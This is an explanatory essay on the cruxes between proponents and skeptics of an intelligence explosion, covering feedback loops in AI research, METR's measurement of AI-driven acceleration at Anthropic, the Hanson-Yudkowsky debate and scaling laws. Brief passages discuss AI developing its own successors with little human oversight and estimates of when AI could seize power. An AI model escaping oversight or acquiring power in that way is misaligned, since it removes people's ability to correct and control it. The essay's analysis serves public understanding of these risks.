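# Cruxes between intelligence explosion proponents and skeptics

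## What an intelligence explosion is and where the two camps part

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which speed it up further, until machines far exceed people at intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments, so parts of the argument can now be checked by measurement. Proponents think an explosion is likely, or likely enough to plan for. Skeptics think it is unlikely, though many expect AI to keep improving fast.

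### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

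Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but people have disputed this ever since. Even if a machine could design a better machine, the improvement might be small, the design might take a long time, or the next improvement might be harder to find. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a question of returns on investment, meaning how much additional capacity for intellectual work a system gains by putting such work into improving itself. If returns are poor, each round adds less than the one before and the gains die out, which he called a "fizzle". Returns slightly above break-even produce "combustion", which is steady compounding like that of the world economy. Only much higher returns that arrive quickly produce an explosion. Yudkowsky expected an explosion, but his paper is useful to both camps because it identifies a quantity they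 could try to estimate.

### The same loop inside an AI company

Good's version waits for a machine that already surpasses everyone. The modern version starts earlier, with systems that merely help.

Suppose a team at an AI company has several ideas for better training methods. They write the code for each and test it on small models, which takes chips and time. Most of the ideas fail. The team combines those that work and uses a large block of chips to train a new model. The company then runs many copies of that model as research assistants, which write code, launch experiments, read the results and perhaps suggest what to try next. If the assistants are useful, the next model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work on its own successor. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic in similar terms.

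The "RSI" in that title stands for recursive self-improvement, a phrase people use for different situations. Some reserve it for AI systems that build their successors with no human involvement, which nobody has reported. At Anthropic in late 2026, people still controlled the research and used the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that the field has long used AI to improve AI. He thinks it is reckless to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. A broad sense of the term, AI systems contributing to the making of more capable successors, covers both situations, so anyone making a claim about RSI has to specify how much people are still doing.

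The loop uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to train models that the company will use or release. Experimental compute is used by researchers to test ideas. Inference compute is used to run trained models, including models working as researchers.

Training compute, which is used to build models, and inference compute, which is used to run them, grow at different rates. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute in notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. It puts the growth of inference compute at about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of given ability falls roughly tenfold a year. Together, the last two rates mean that the number of AI "researchers" a company could run rises about 25-fold a year. Proponents rely heavily on the contrast with human research effort,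 which grows less than 5 percent a year.

But cheaper inference does not by itself give all those researchers more chips to test their ideas on. It is hard to say how much this matters. In the discussion under an essay by the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen, one guess, based partly on informal polls, is that people working on AI capabilities would go about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, after they had adapted. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow research, but much less than proportionally.

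### Three loops and their delays

AI can improve AI through hardware as well as software. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and the methods for getting more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the kind of design work done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML so that each chip can do more computation, and those chips are used to train better systems. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by taking over every step from mining the raw materials to building and operating the factories.

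Each loop has a delay between an improvement and its effect on the next round. Training a leading new model takes about three months, although adjusting an existing one can take days or weeks. A new chip design takes many months to put into factories and print in quantity. Building new factories takes years. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to automate the loops in the same order, because software work is entirely virtual and the companies doing it own the data that automation requires, whereas chip production needs advanced robots.

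Their estimates, which they call very rough, are below. "Effective compute" counts efficiency gains as extra computation, and one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
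| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

The odds assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not interfere. On the same assumptions, Forethought gives about 75 percent for the software and chip technology loops together and about 90 percent for all three. Someone could therefore reject a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone with the stock of chips held fixed, and still expect a slower explosion that depends on factories.

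The delay in the loop matters as much as its strength. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each generation of neutrons produced 1.0006 times as many in the next. Because a small fraction of the neutrons came late, the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to shut it down. With the same multiplication factor and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

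Most of the argument is about the software loop because it is the fast one and could run inside a single company. Expanding chip production would involve suppliers and governments, and the world would notice. Greenblatt and Mallen therefore prefer to ask whether a developer could build AI capable of seizing power before using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold. They think this is about 75 percent likely to be feasible if AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040. Their answer doesn't depend entirely on an explosion, because a single burst of faster research might produce AI that capable even if the burst then faded.

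### Four claims that people run together

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) splits the outlook common among AI safety researchers into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world. He notes that each combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there. Dividing self-improvement in two gives four claims, and skeptics differ on which they first reject: AI speeds up AI research; the speed-up sustains itself without more chips; it continues far past human ability; and that ability quickly translates into effects on the world.

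Hardly anyone now disputes the first step, that AI helps to improve AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, study finds* reports that METR found the company's benchmark performance had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR also judged that the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. The size of the effect is open to argument, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Skeptics can accept that there is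 some effect and still doubt that an explosion will follow. The technologist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, began his argument against an explosion by accepting that AI already helps to improve itself.

Naam objects to the idea that the speed-up sustains itself. A one-time doubling of research speed would make progress faster but wouldn't cause an explosion, which requires each gain to bring the next one sooner. If better software doubles AI research labor in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, and each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, they will all happen within two years. If the doublings instead take twelve months, then twenty-four, then forty-eight, progress is slowing even though the systems are still improving. In the simplest models, whether the doublings speed up depends on whether r, the number of times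 software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, is above 1.

Davidson and his co-authors put the chance that software alone clears this bar at about even. Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He was writing in September 2026, before METR published its findings. Those findings do not refute him, since a measured doubling of pace can be a one-time gain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) responded to METR's report with a naive extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, which Naam doubts.

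In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes that growth would keep accelerating through the several orders of magnitude beyond that level. Even doubling every two years, intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and many proponents have had something faster in mind. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling takes seven and a half months, but the curve shoots up to infinity at month 18, passing a thousandfold gain only days earlier. As a caution, Thorstad cites world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

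The example shows that a curve can bend, but predicting where this one would bend requires an estimate of how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and his co-authors divide their 12 orders of magnitude for software into about five to make AI training as efficient as human learning and about seven beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. Yet in one scenario they find fairly plausible, a software explosion slows after only about three. It is also an open question how much intelligence an order of magnitude of effective compute adds, and they assume that the recent relationship holds when they convert orders of magnitude into leaps in capability.

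The two camps also disagree about the effects on the world. Forethought expects advanced AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with the largest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree most sharply on this point. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the transformation will take decades, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly however capable the tools become. Noah Smith, an economics writer who calls himself agnostic about the explosion, doubts in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that it is the right thing to discuss. He thinks AI will probably be strongly superhuman in most respects soon, with or without an explosion.

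Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and head of the AI Futures Project, accepts all four claims and expects events to move quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, another proponent, disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the timetable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, but puts it below 50 percent.

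### The cruxes

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Many disputed claims aren't cruxes. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and remains a skeptic, so that claim isn't a crux for him. The strength of the feedback loop is a crux for Naam, because his argument would fail if the loop were ten times stronger than he estimates. Four questions come closest to being cruxes for the debate as a whole.

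- Can research labor replace computing power? If it can't, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend their time waiting for experiments, and progress would fall back to the pace at which factories supply more chips.
- Is intelligence one capacity or many skills? If it is one, a system that becomes excellent at AI research should soon be excellent at most other things, whereas a collection of separate skills could leave it superhuman at programming and still poor at choosing what to study.
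- How strong is the feedback? The answer separates a burst of faster progress that fades from one that compounds, and two people who agree on everything happening inside AI companies today can still differ on it.
- How far do physical experiments set the pace? Where knowledge has to come from cells, materials or machines that take their own time, even a vastly superhuman researcher would have to wait for results, and both the chip loops and the effects on the wider world would move more slowly.

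## Older objections that deep learning has weakened

Many early doubts about an intelligence explosion were predictions about what machines would be unable to do, so we can check them. Since 2012 most progress in AI has come from deep learning, in which engineers train a large neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on examples instead of writing rules for each task. Four of the old predictions, including one that proponents shared, have fared badly since then. This removes some reasons for thinking an explosion impossible, but it doesn't show that one is coming.

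### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for about a month on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could "foom", or improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

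Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would far exceed human ability within weeks or even hours, though he said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson also took machine intelligence seriously, and thought history gave reason to watch for a shift, sometime in the next century, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest, and expected AIs to improve together, as an industry.

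They also disagreed about what ability consists of. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that people can add or swap. He thought that ability came mostly from content, and that a large community needed a long time to accumulate it. One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s had a team build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It looked well placed to set off a runaway loop, if any small group could. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

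Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million. He guessed that growing from unimportance to world domination would take about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that far fewer doublings would be enough once an AI had reached a critical point. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two important ones, would take AI from below human level to above it.

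Hanson called the idea of creating human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". He had more hope for Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements. In the comments under his post, Hanson said that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writing. A reader asked whether anyone really envisioned an AI that would skip the curated database and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

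Other technologists held similar views. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, quotes Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld computer company Palm. He thought intelligent machines, like people, would need training in particular domains, which would take time and deliberate attention.

### How the two sides did

Things happened roughly as the reader described. Companies train language models on a significant fraction of everything people have written, and a single network learns from that text to translate, write programs and answer questions about law or medicine, without needing Cyc. Hanson had backed away from Cyc somewhat by 2011, when he conceded that it might hold too little information or store it in the wrong format.

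If he had been right that each skill needs its own separately built stock of knowledge, an AI that improved one part of itself would gain little elsewhere. But a better general learning method can improve speech recognition, programming and image analysis together. An AI that finds one might become better at many things, including the AI research that would drive an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which he dismissed as almost entirely fake knowledge, but he didn't foresee what would replace it. He recalled answering "I think emphatically not" when asked whether he was using neural networks. He also expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

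AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on graphics chips, which let its developers make it far bigger than they otherwise could have. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective on the two men's predictions, says the computation used in machine learning runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. It counts this in favor of Hanson, who had written that AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people use old methods more vigorously.

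Hanson was also closer to right about whether progress would spread. Yudkowsky concluded from the incompatible AI designs of 2008 that different AIs' thoughts would, in effect, be written in different languages. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as those of cars and computers had. Most researchers have since settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. Engineers now reuse parts of one network in another. They can even average the parameters of two image generators that started from the same model and get a sensible blend.

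The retrospective puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, though it says someone who gave enough weight to Cyc might call it a draw. Hanson lost on the narrower question of whether one method can learn many different things. Yudkowsky has since claimed that language models support him more strongly than he had argued at the time, because a simpler design generalized further than he expected. But the retrospective's author searched the book for a clear version of that prediction and couldn't find one. A reader reviewing the retrospective was harsher on both men, suggesting that a prediction might have been no better than astrology if people still disagree about how it turned out.

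Hanson has kept the core of his position. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the specific ones. This could also be true of a language model, since training may have packed thousands of narrow skills into one network, and improving some would not necessarily improve the rest. The fact that one training method works for many skills can't settle this, but correlations between benchmark scores offer some evidence.

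### Breadth learned from human text

A skeptic can also point out that language models acquired their breadth from books, websites and computer code that people had written. Their success shows that a machine can imitate accumulated knowledge, but an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can improve on it.

Hanson had partly anticipated this. He explained in 2008 that by content he meant anything that helps a system direct its attention well, and that an AI would need some way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage." Language models do this, though nobody entered the facts by hand. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky emphasized architecture. He said that people outcompeted other animals, despite the animals' head start of millions of years, because people had the architecture to develop such knowledge. Hanson thought that if some people were given better-designed brains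 but left isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had a civilization's knowledge.

There is good evidence that human-made material matters. Google's report on its language model PaLM 2 lists 18 authors for the work on data, more than for the architecture. DeepMind first trained its StarCraft II player on human games. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go in 2017 without using any human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that progress quickly without much content. His reply is fair, since most work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that Go has.

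Skeptics are right that a chatbot's broad knowledge, learned from text, is no evidence of self-improvement, and proponents are wrong to cite it as the first stage of an explosion. But that doesn't make Hanson's original prediction right, because he doubted that a general method could learn so much human knowledge from raw data at all. The case for an explosion also doesn't require an AI to have gained its abilities unaided. Human scientists learn most of what they know from other people, and some of them then discover something new.

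To block the loop, a skeptic must also claim that a system trained on human writing will stay close to the level of the people who wrote it. This claim already looks too strong where a computer can check the answers, since AI systems have produced new results in mathematics. It is more plausible for knowledge that people never wrote down. The retrospective's examples include how to swing an axe, calm a crying baby and run a large team of AI researchers. If choosing good research projects depends mostly on that kind of experience, a model could know the entire literature and still need people to tell it what to work on.

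### Language without a body or hand-entered facts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human common sense depends on having a body and on skills that nobody can reduce to rules. He was mainly criticizing programs that followed explicit rules. As David Chalmers points out in a passage quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, perhaps one like a neural network.

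Lenat thought the rules could work if there were enough of them. In the abstract of *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk from about 2007, he blamed AI's slow progress on computers' lack of the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. His team was entering that knowledge by hand. If either man was right, a program with no body and no hand-entered facts should have remained poor at ordinary conversation.

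Language models routinely hold such conversations. Cyc's owner now advertises 25 million logical statements, but machine learning does better at almost everything people might use them for. Cyc's one remaining advantage is that a person can audit how it reached a conclusion.

Yudkowsky proposed a test in 2008 that helps explain the difference. The test replaces every English name in a program with a random symbol and checks what the program can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, because "bishop" was only a label for the programmers. Cyc, he thought, would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic, because its human readers had been supplying the meaning. Hanson objected that the test was unfair to anything that works through conversation, since a person couldn't converse either if every word they heard or spoke were scrambled.

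Language models receive words as arbitrary code numbers, and they would learn the same patterns if engineers shuffled the numbers before training. They become competent by learning how words occur together, without any definitions from a programmer. A skeptic in Dreyfus's tradition can reply that the model has still never touched an apple, and may lack some understanding that comes only from doing so. But this matters for an intelligence explosion only if the missing understanding makes the model worse at research. Engineers have also found it fairly easy to adapt language models to handle images, so a model that learns language first can still gain a form of perception later.

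A more practical version of the objection has held up better. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore thought that even if machines became intellectually superior, they wouldn't close the gap with humans, as far as he could see, partly because humans can manipulate objects with their hands. Software research doesn't require this ability, but chip factories, mines and biology laboratories need either human hands or robots that can replace them.

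### Building minds without a theory of them

Some people expected human-level AI to come only after a theory of intelligence, and the history of flight made that sensible. Engineers found aircraft much easier to build once they understood lift than when they knew only that birds could fly. Yudkowsky used this comparison in 2008 against researchers who hoped to build minds they couldn't explain. He also compared them to alchemists, who memorized what acids did without knowing that atoms existed.

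Yudkowsky listed several ways people convinced themselves they could avoid the hard thinking. One was to estimate how many operations a brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that could match it and run the best available neural network algorithms. Another was to scan a brain and copy it piece by piece. He conceded that copying a brain, or evolving a mind with an enormous amount of computation, would work eventually, but he didn't concede this about running neural networks on a supercomputer, which is by far the closest to what companies went on to do.

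He didn't claim that a theory was strictly necessary, and the outcome he feared most was an explosion set off by researchers with shallow insights. But he thought people without deep insight had little reason to expect success, and the engineers who built modern language models succeeded without it. They knew how to train a network and could measure whether a larger one did better, but they couldn't explain in any detail how a network produced its answers.

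Hanson doubted that great insights would come often enough to rely on, and said that some systems can be mastered only by learning a mass of details. He leaned toward copying the brain, and thought emulations, or brains scanned and run as software, were slightly more likely to arrive before human-programmed AI than after it. Emulations have not come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that Hanson's position now seems less relevant, partly because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. So AI progress has not required understanding the brain or even copying it.

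In a later discussion, Yudkowsky defended his view by attributing recent AI's enormous use of computation to the limitations of researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. If he is right, a theory of intelligence could still greatly reduce the computation AI needs, and an AI might be the one to find it. This is hard to test for now, because nobody has built a capable general system with little computation.

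Working without a theory could slow a loop, because researchers who don't understand why a method works have to test bad ideas they could otherwise have ruled out on paper, and tests need chips. Another problem, which Yudkowsky was already pointing out in 2008, is that people who build a mind they don't understand can't predict that it will behave well.

### Machines in the research laboratory

An intelligence explosion can't begin if machines can't do research. One argument that they can't came from the philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic contains a true statement it can't prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, so no machine can fully match a human mind. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough by itself for a machine to mean or understand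 anything.

Neither argument rules out a useful AI research assistant. Lucas's argument relies on a statement constructed so that a particular system cannot prove it, and a laboratory that wants faster code or a better training method will rarely need to prove such a statement. Searle's argument is about understanding, but Chalmers suggests measuring intelligence purely by what a system does. If a machine proposes a training method that works, engineers can use it whether or not the machine understood anything.

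The record of self-improving programs gave better grounds for doubt. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that the most sophisticated one ever built might still be Eurisko, which Lenat had written before Cyc. Eurisko could revise some of its own rules of thumb, including rules for finding new rules, and the revisions helped for a while before the gains tapered off. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky gave a simpler example, an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When applied to its own code, it may become, say, 50 percent faster. A second pass gains nothing more, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimizations.

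Some proponents agreed that existing machines fell far short. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) argued that an explosion could begin only once an AI understood its own design and was capable enough to work in an AI research laboratory. A general-purpose household robot wouldn't be enough. Until then there would be "just growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought would still limit progress.

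AI systems now do a lot of work in AI laboratories without meeting that standard. If METR is even roughly right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, Loosemore was wrong to expect growth as usual until a machine met it. He may still be right about the limiting step. Assistants that write code ten times faster save less time than they seem to if the project then waits a week for a person to interpret the results. The compiler also remains a useful warning that self-improvement can stop after one round.

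| Objection | What it predicted | What happened | What a skeptic can still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rests on separately built content and modules (Hanson, 2008) | Raw data and a general architecture won't produce broad ability; Cyc will be useful before random human writing is | One learning method now covers many fields, and companies train it on ordinary text | The knowledge came from people, some of it isn't written down, and the network may hold many narrow skills |
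| Language and common sense need a body or hand-entered knowledge (Dreyfus, 1972; Lenat, from 1984) | Programs with neither will remain poor at ordinary conversation | Language models converse well after learning from text | Factories and many experiments need hands or robots, and some understanding may require physical experience |
| Human-level AI needs a theory of the mind or brain (Yudkowsky, 2008, in a weaker form) | Researchers without deep insight have little reason to expect success | Engineers built broadly capable systems whose workings they couldn't explain | Without a theory, researchers need more trials and can't predict how a system will behave |
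| Machines can't contribute to research (suggested by Lucas's argument of 1961 and the failure of Eurisko) | The loop never begins, or stops after a few gains | AI systems contribute to AI research, with people still in charge | People may remain the slowest step, and the gains may not compound |

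## Older objections that deep learning has strengthened

Those failed predictions matter little to Thorstad, who questions how long fast growth could last. Proponents expect machines to exceed people in intelligence by perhaps as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible, but he thinks that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence and that its leading defenders haven't given any. Most of his examples come from chips, medicine and farming. Deep learning adds examples from AI itself, and several of them support his argument.

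### Thorstad's case against fast growth

His central argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

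In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) also found that research productivity, the growth each researcher yields, had fallen across many industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

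Thorstad allows that AI researchers would cope more easily than people with the mass of existing knowledge, which is one reason human research slows down. But the easy discoveries have already been made, which makes further progress harder for AI and people alike, and even a modest decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

He adds that a single bottleneck can limit the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole computation runs at most ten times faster. Hardware has limits too. Chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

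Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as the hardware it runs on. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

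Chalmers, a philosopher who defended the intelligence explosion, assumed that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that a relatively small difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single, very early moment in history, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design skill, since people cleverer than Turing might have been much worse at designing computers.

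Bostrom models the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power", the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is proportional to I, so it is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Growth is then proportional to I², and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

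Bostrom supported this assumption by imagining that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was about right for Moore's law combined with better software. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and that having more transistors is not the same as having more intelligence.

Thorstad's point about rising research effort is weaker than he suggests. Between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. If the research workforce had grown as fast as transistor counts, it would easily have outpaced the growing difficulty of finding ideas. So an explosion can still happen as ideas get harder to find, if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. The parameter r expresses this comparison. Thorstad's objection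 depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Deep learning provides better evidence on that claim than chess ratings did.

### Power laws

Developers training a language model track its loss, which is low if the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with a few hundred to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a regular curve. With the best use of compute, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute.

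Because the exponent is so small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Cutting loss by 10 percent takes about 8 times the compute, since k^(−0.05) = 0.9 when k = 0.9^(−20). A second 10 percent cut brings the total to about 68 times, and halving the original loss would take about a million times. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they noted that it had to flatten before loss reached zero.

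Later fits changed the numbers, and newer formulas usually include a floor because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the loss is L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor, C is compute and α is the scaling exponent. Only the part of the loss above L∞ shrinks as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 1.7 and the exponent is 0.15. Cutting the loss by 10 percent from 4.0 to 3.6 then takes about 3.6 times the compute, but cutting it by 10 percent from 2.0 to 1.8 takes about 1,500 times.

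The exponent also depends on how researchers run the experiment. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that Kaplan's result roughly agrees with that of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study, after adjustments for how each team counted compute, the smaller scale of Kaplan's models and the missing floor. The factor of 8 therefore describes the early results well but is a poor basis for predicting what the next model will cost.

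Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability, because it averages over every word, and most words are easy to guess or unimportant. A small fall in loss might come from the few words that matter, such as the step that makes a proof work. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 in 2023, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used a fifth as many for its V3.2 model of December 2025. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI and V3.2 scores 146. Some of that improvement comes from extra computation when answering, but if training compute rigidly determined ability, V3.2 would have scored lower than GPT-4.

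Proponents see more efficient algorithms as the way around the power law. A company that makes training eight times as efficient gets the same benefit as one that buys eight times the compute, and AI could find these efficiency gains. Chinchilla was one such gain. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for larger models, with relatively little more data, but Chinchilla's developers found that data should grow as fast as model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) counts the switch to Chinchilla's approach as a multiplier on compute.

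The original advice seems to have rested partly on technical choices. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to reproducing it by matching Kaplan's training schedule and way of counting parameters. An AI that was good at noticing such details could be as useful as a large number of extra chips. But the supply of such savings is also limited, and we learn little about how many mistaken recipes remain from correcting one.

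### Paying for progress

Skeptics also point out how much money deep learning has needed. Forethought estimates that training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law. Chips designed for AI have closed some of the gap, but developers have also had to buy many more chips and run them for longer. No company can do this indefinitely. If a billion-dollar budget tripled every year, it would reach about $59 trillion in a decade, around half of what the world now produces in a year. If AI progress depends on spending growth like this, it will slow when that growth slows.

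Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a skeptical response to *AI 2027*, argues that progress is "too correlated with increased compute" for a self-sustaining loop. It describes AI research as messy work in which people look through data, build intuitions and sometimes gamble on a large training run on a hunch. For example, while developing a model called Tülu 3, the author's team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. The author considers this a lucky find that steady optimization would not have reached.

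A commenter under the post, who thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely, replied that the largest speed-ups in *AI 2027* don't come from faster coding. In that forecast, AI that fully automates research engineering makes progress about five times faster, though the commenter would guess three. From there, people without AI help would need about five more years to build an AI that beats the best humans at all of AI research, including the messy parts, but AI help shortens that time. A fifth of the company's compute could then run 200,000 copies of that AI at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million researchers.

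The argument is that with AI running the experiments, the company would learn much more from the chips it already had. The forecast allows for steeply diminishing returns, since those 8 million researchers make progress only about 25 times faster. But even this speedup assumes the company has enough chips for the experiments they would want to run, and it's a projection about systems that don't exist yet.

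The Interconnects post predicted a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, but METR has since measured an acceleration at Anthropic. The post also predicted that companies would devote a shrinking share of their compute to research and a growing share to serving customers. This is a sensible test, because a company that believed its research was about to speed itself up would have good reason to shift compute toward research.

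### Networks that no one can read

Early accounts described a machine that would search its own source code for clumsy routines and write better ones. Eurisko did something like this with its rules of thumb. A language model offers much less to rewrite, because the program that runs it is fairly short. Nearly all its ability, including its knowledge of chemistry and its skill at planning, lies in billions of numbers that training has set, and the model has no special insight into what those numbers mean.

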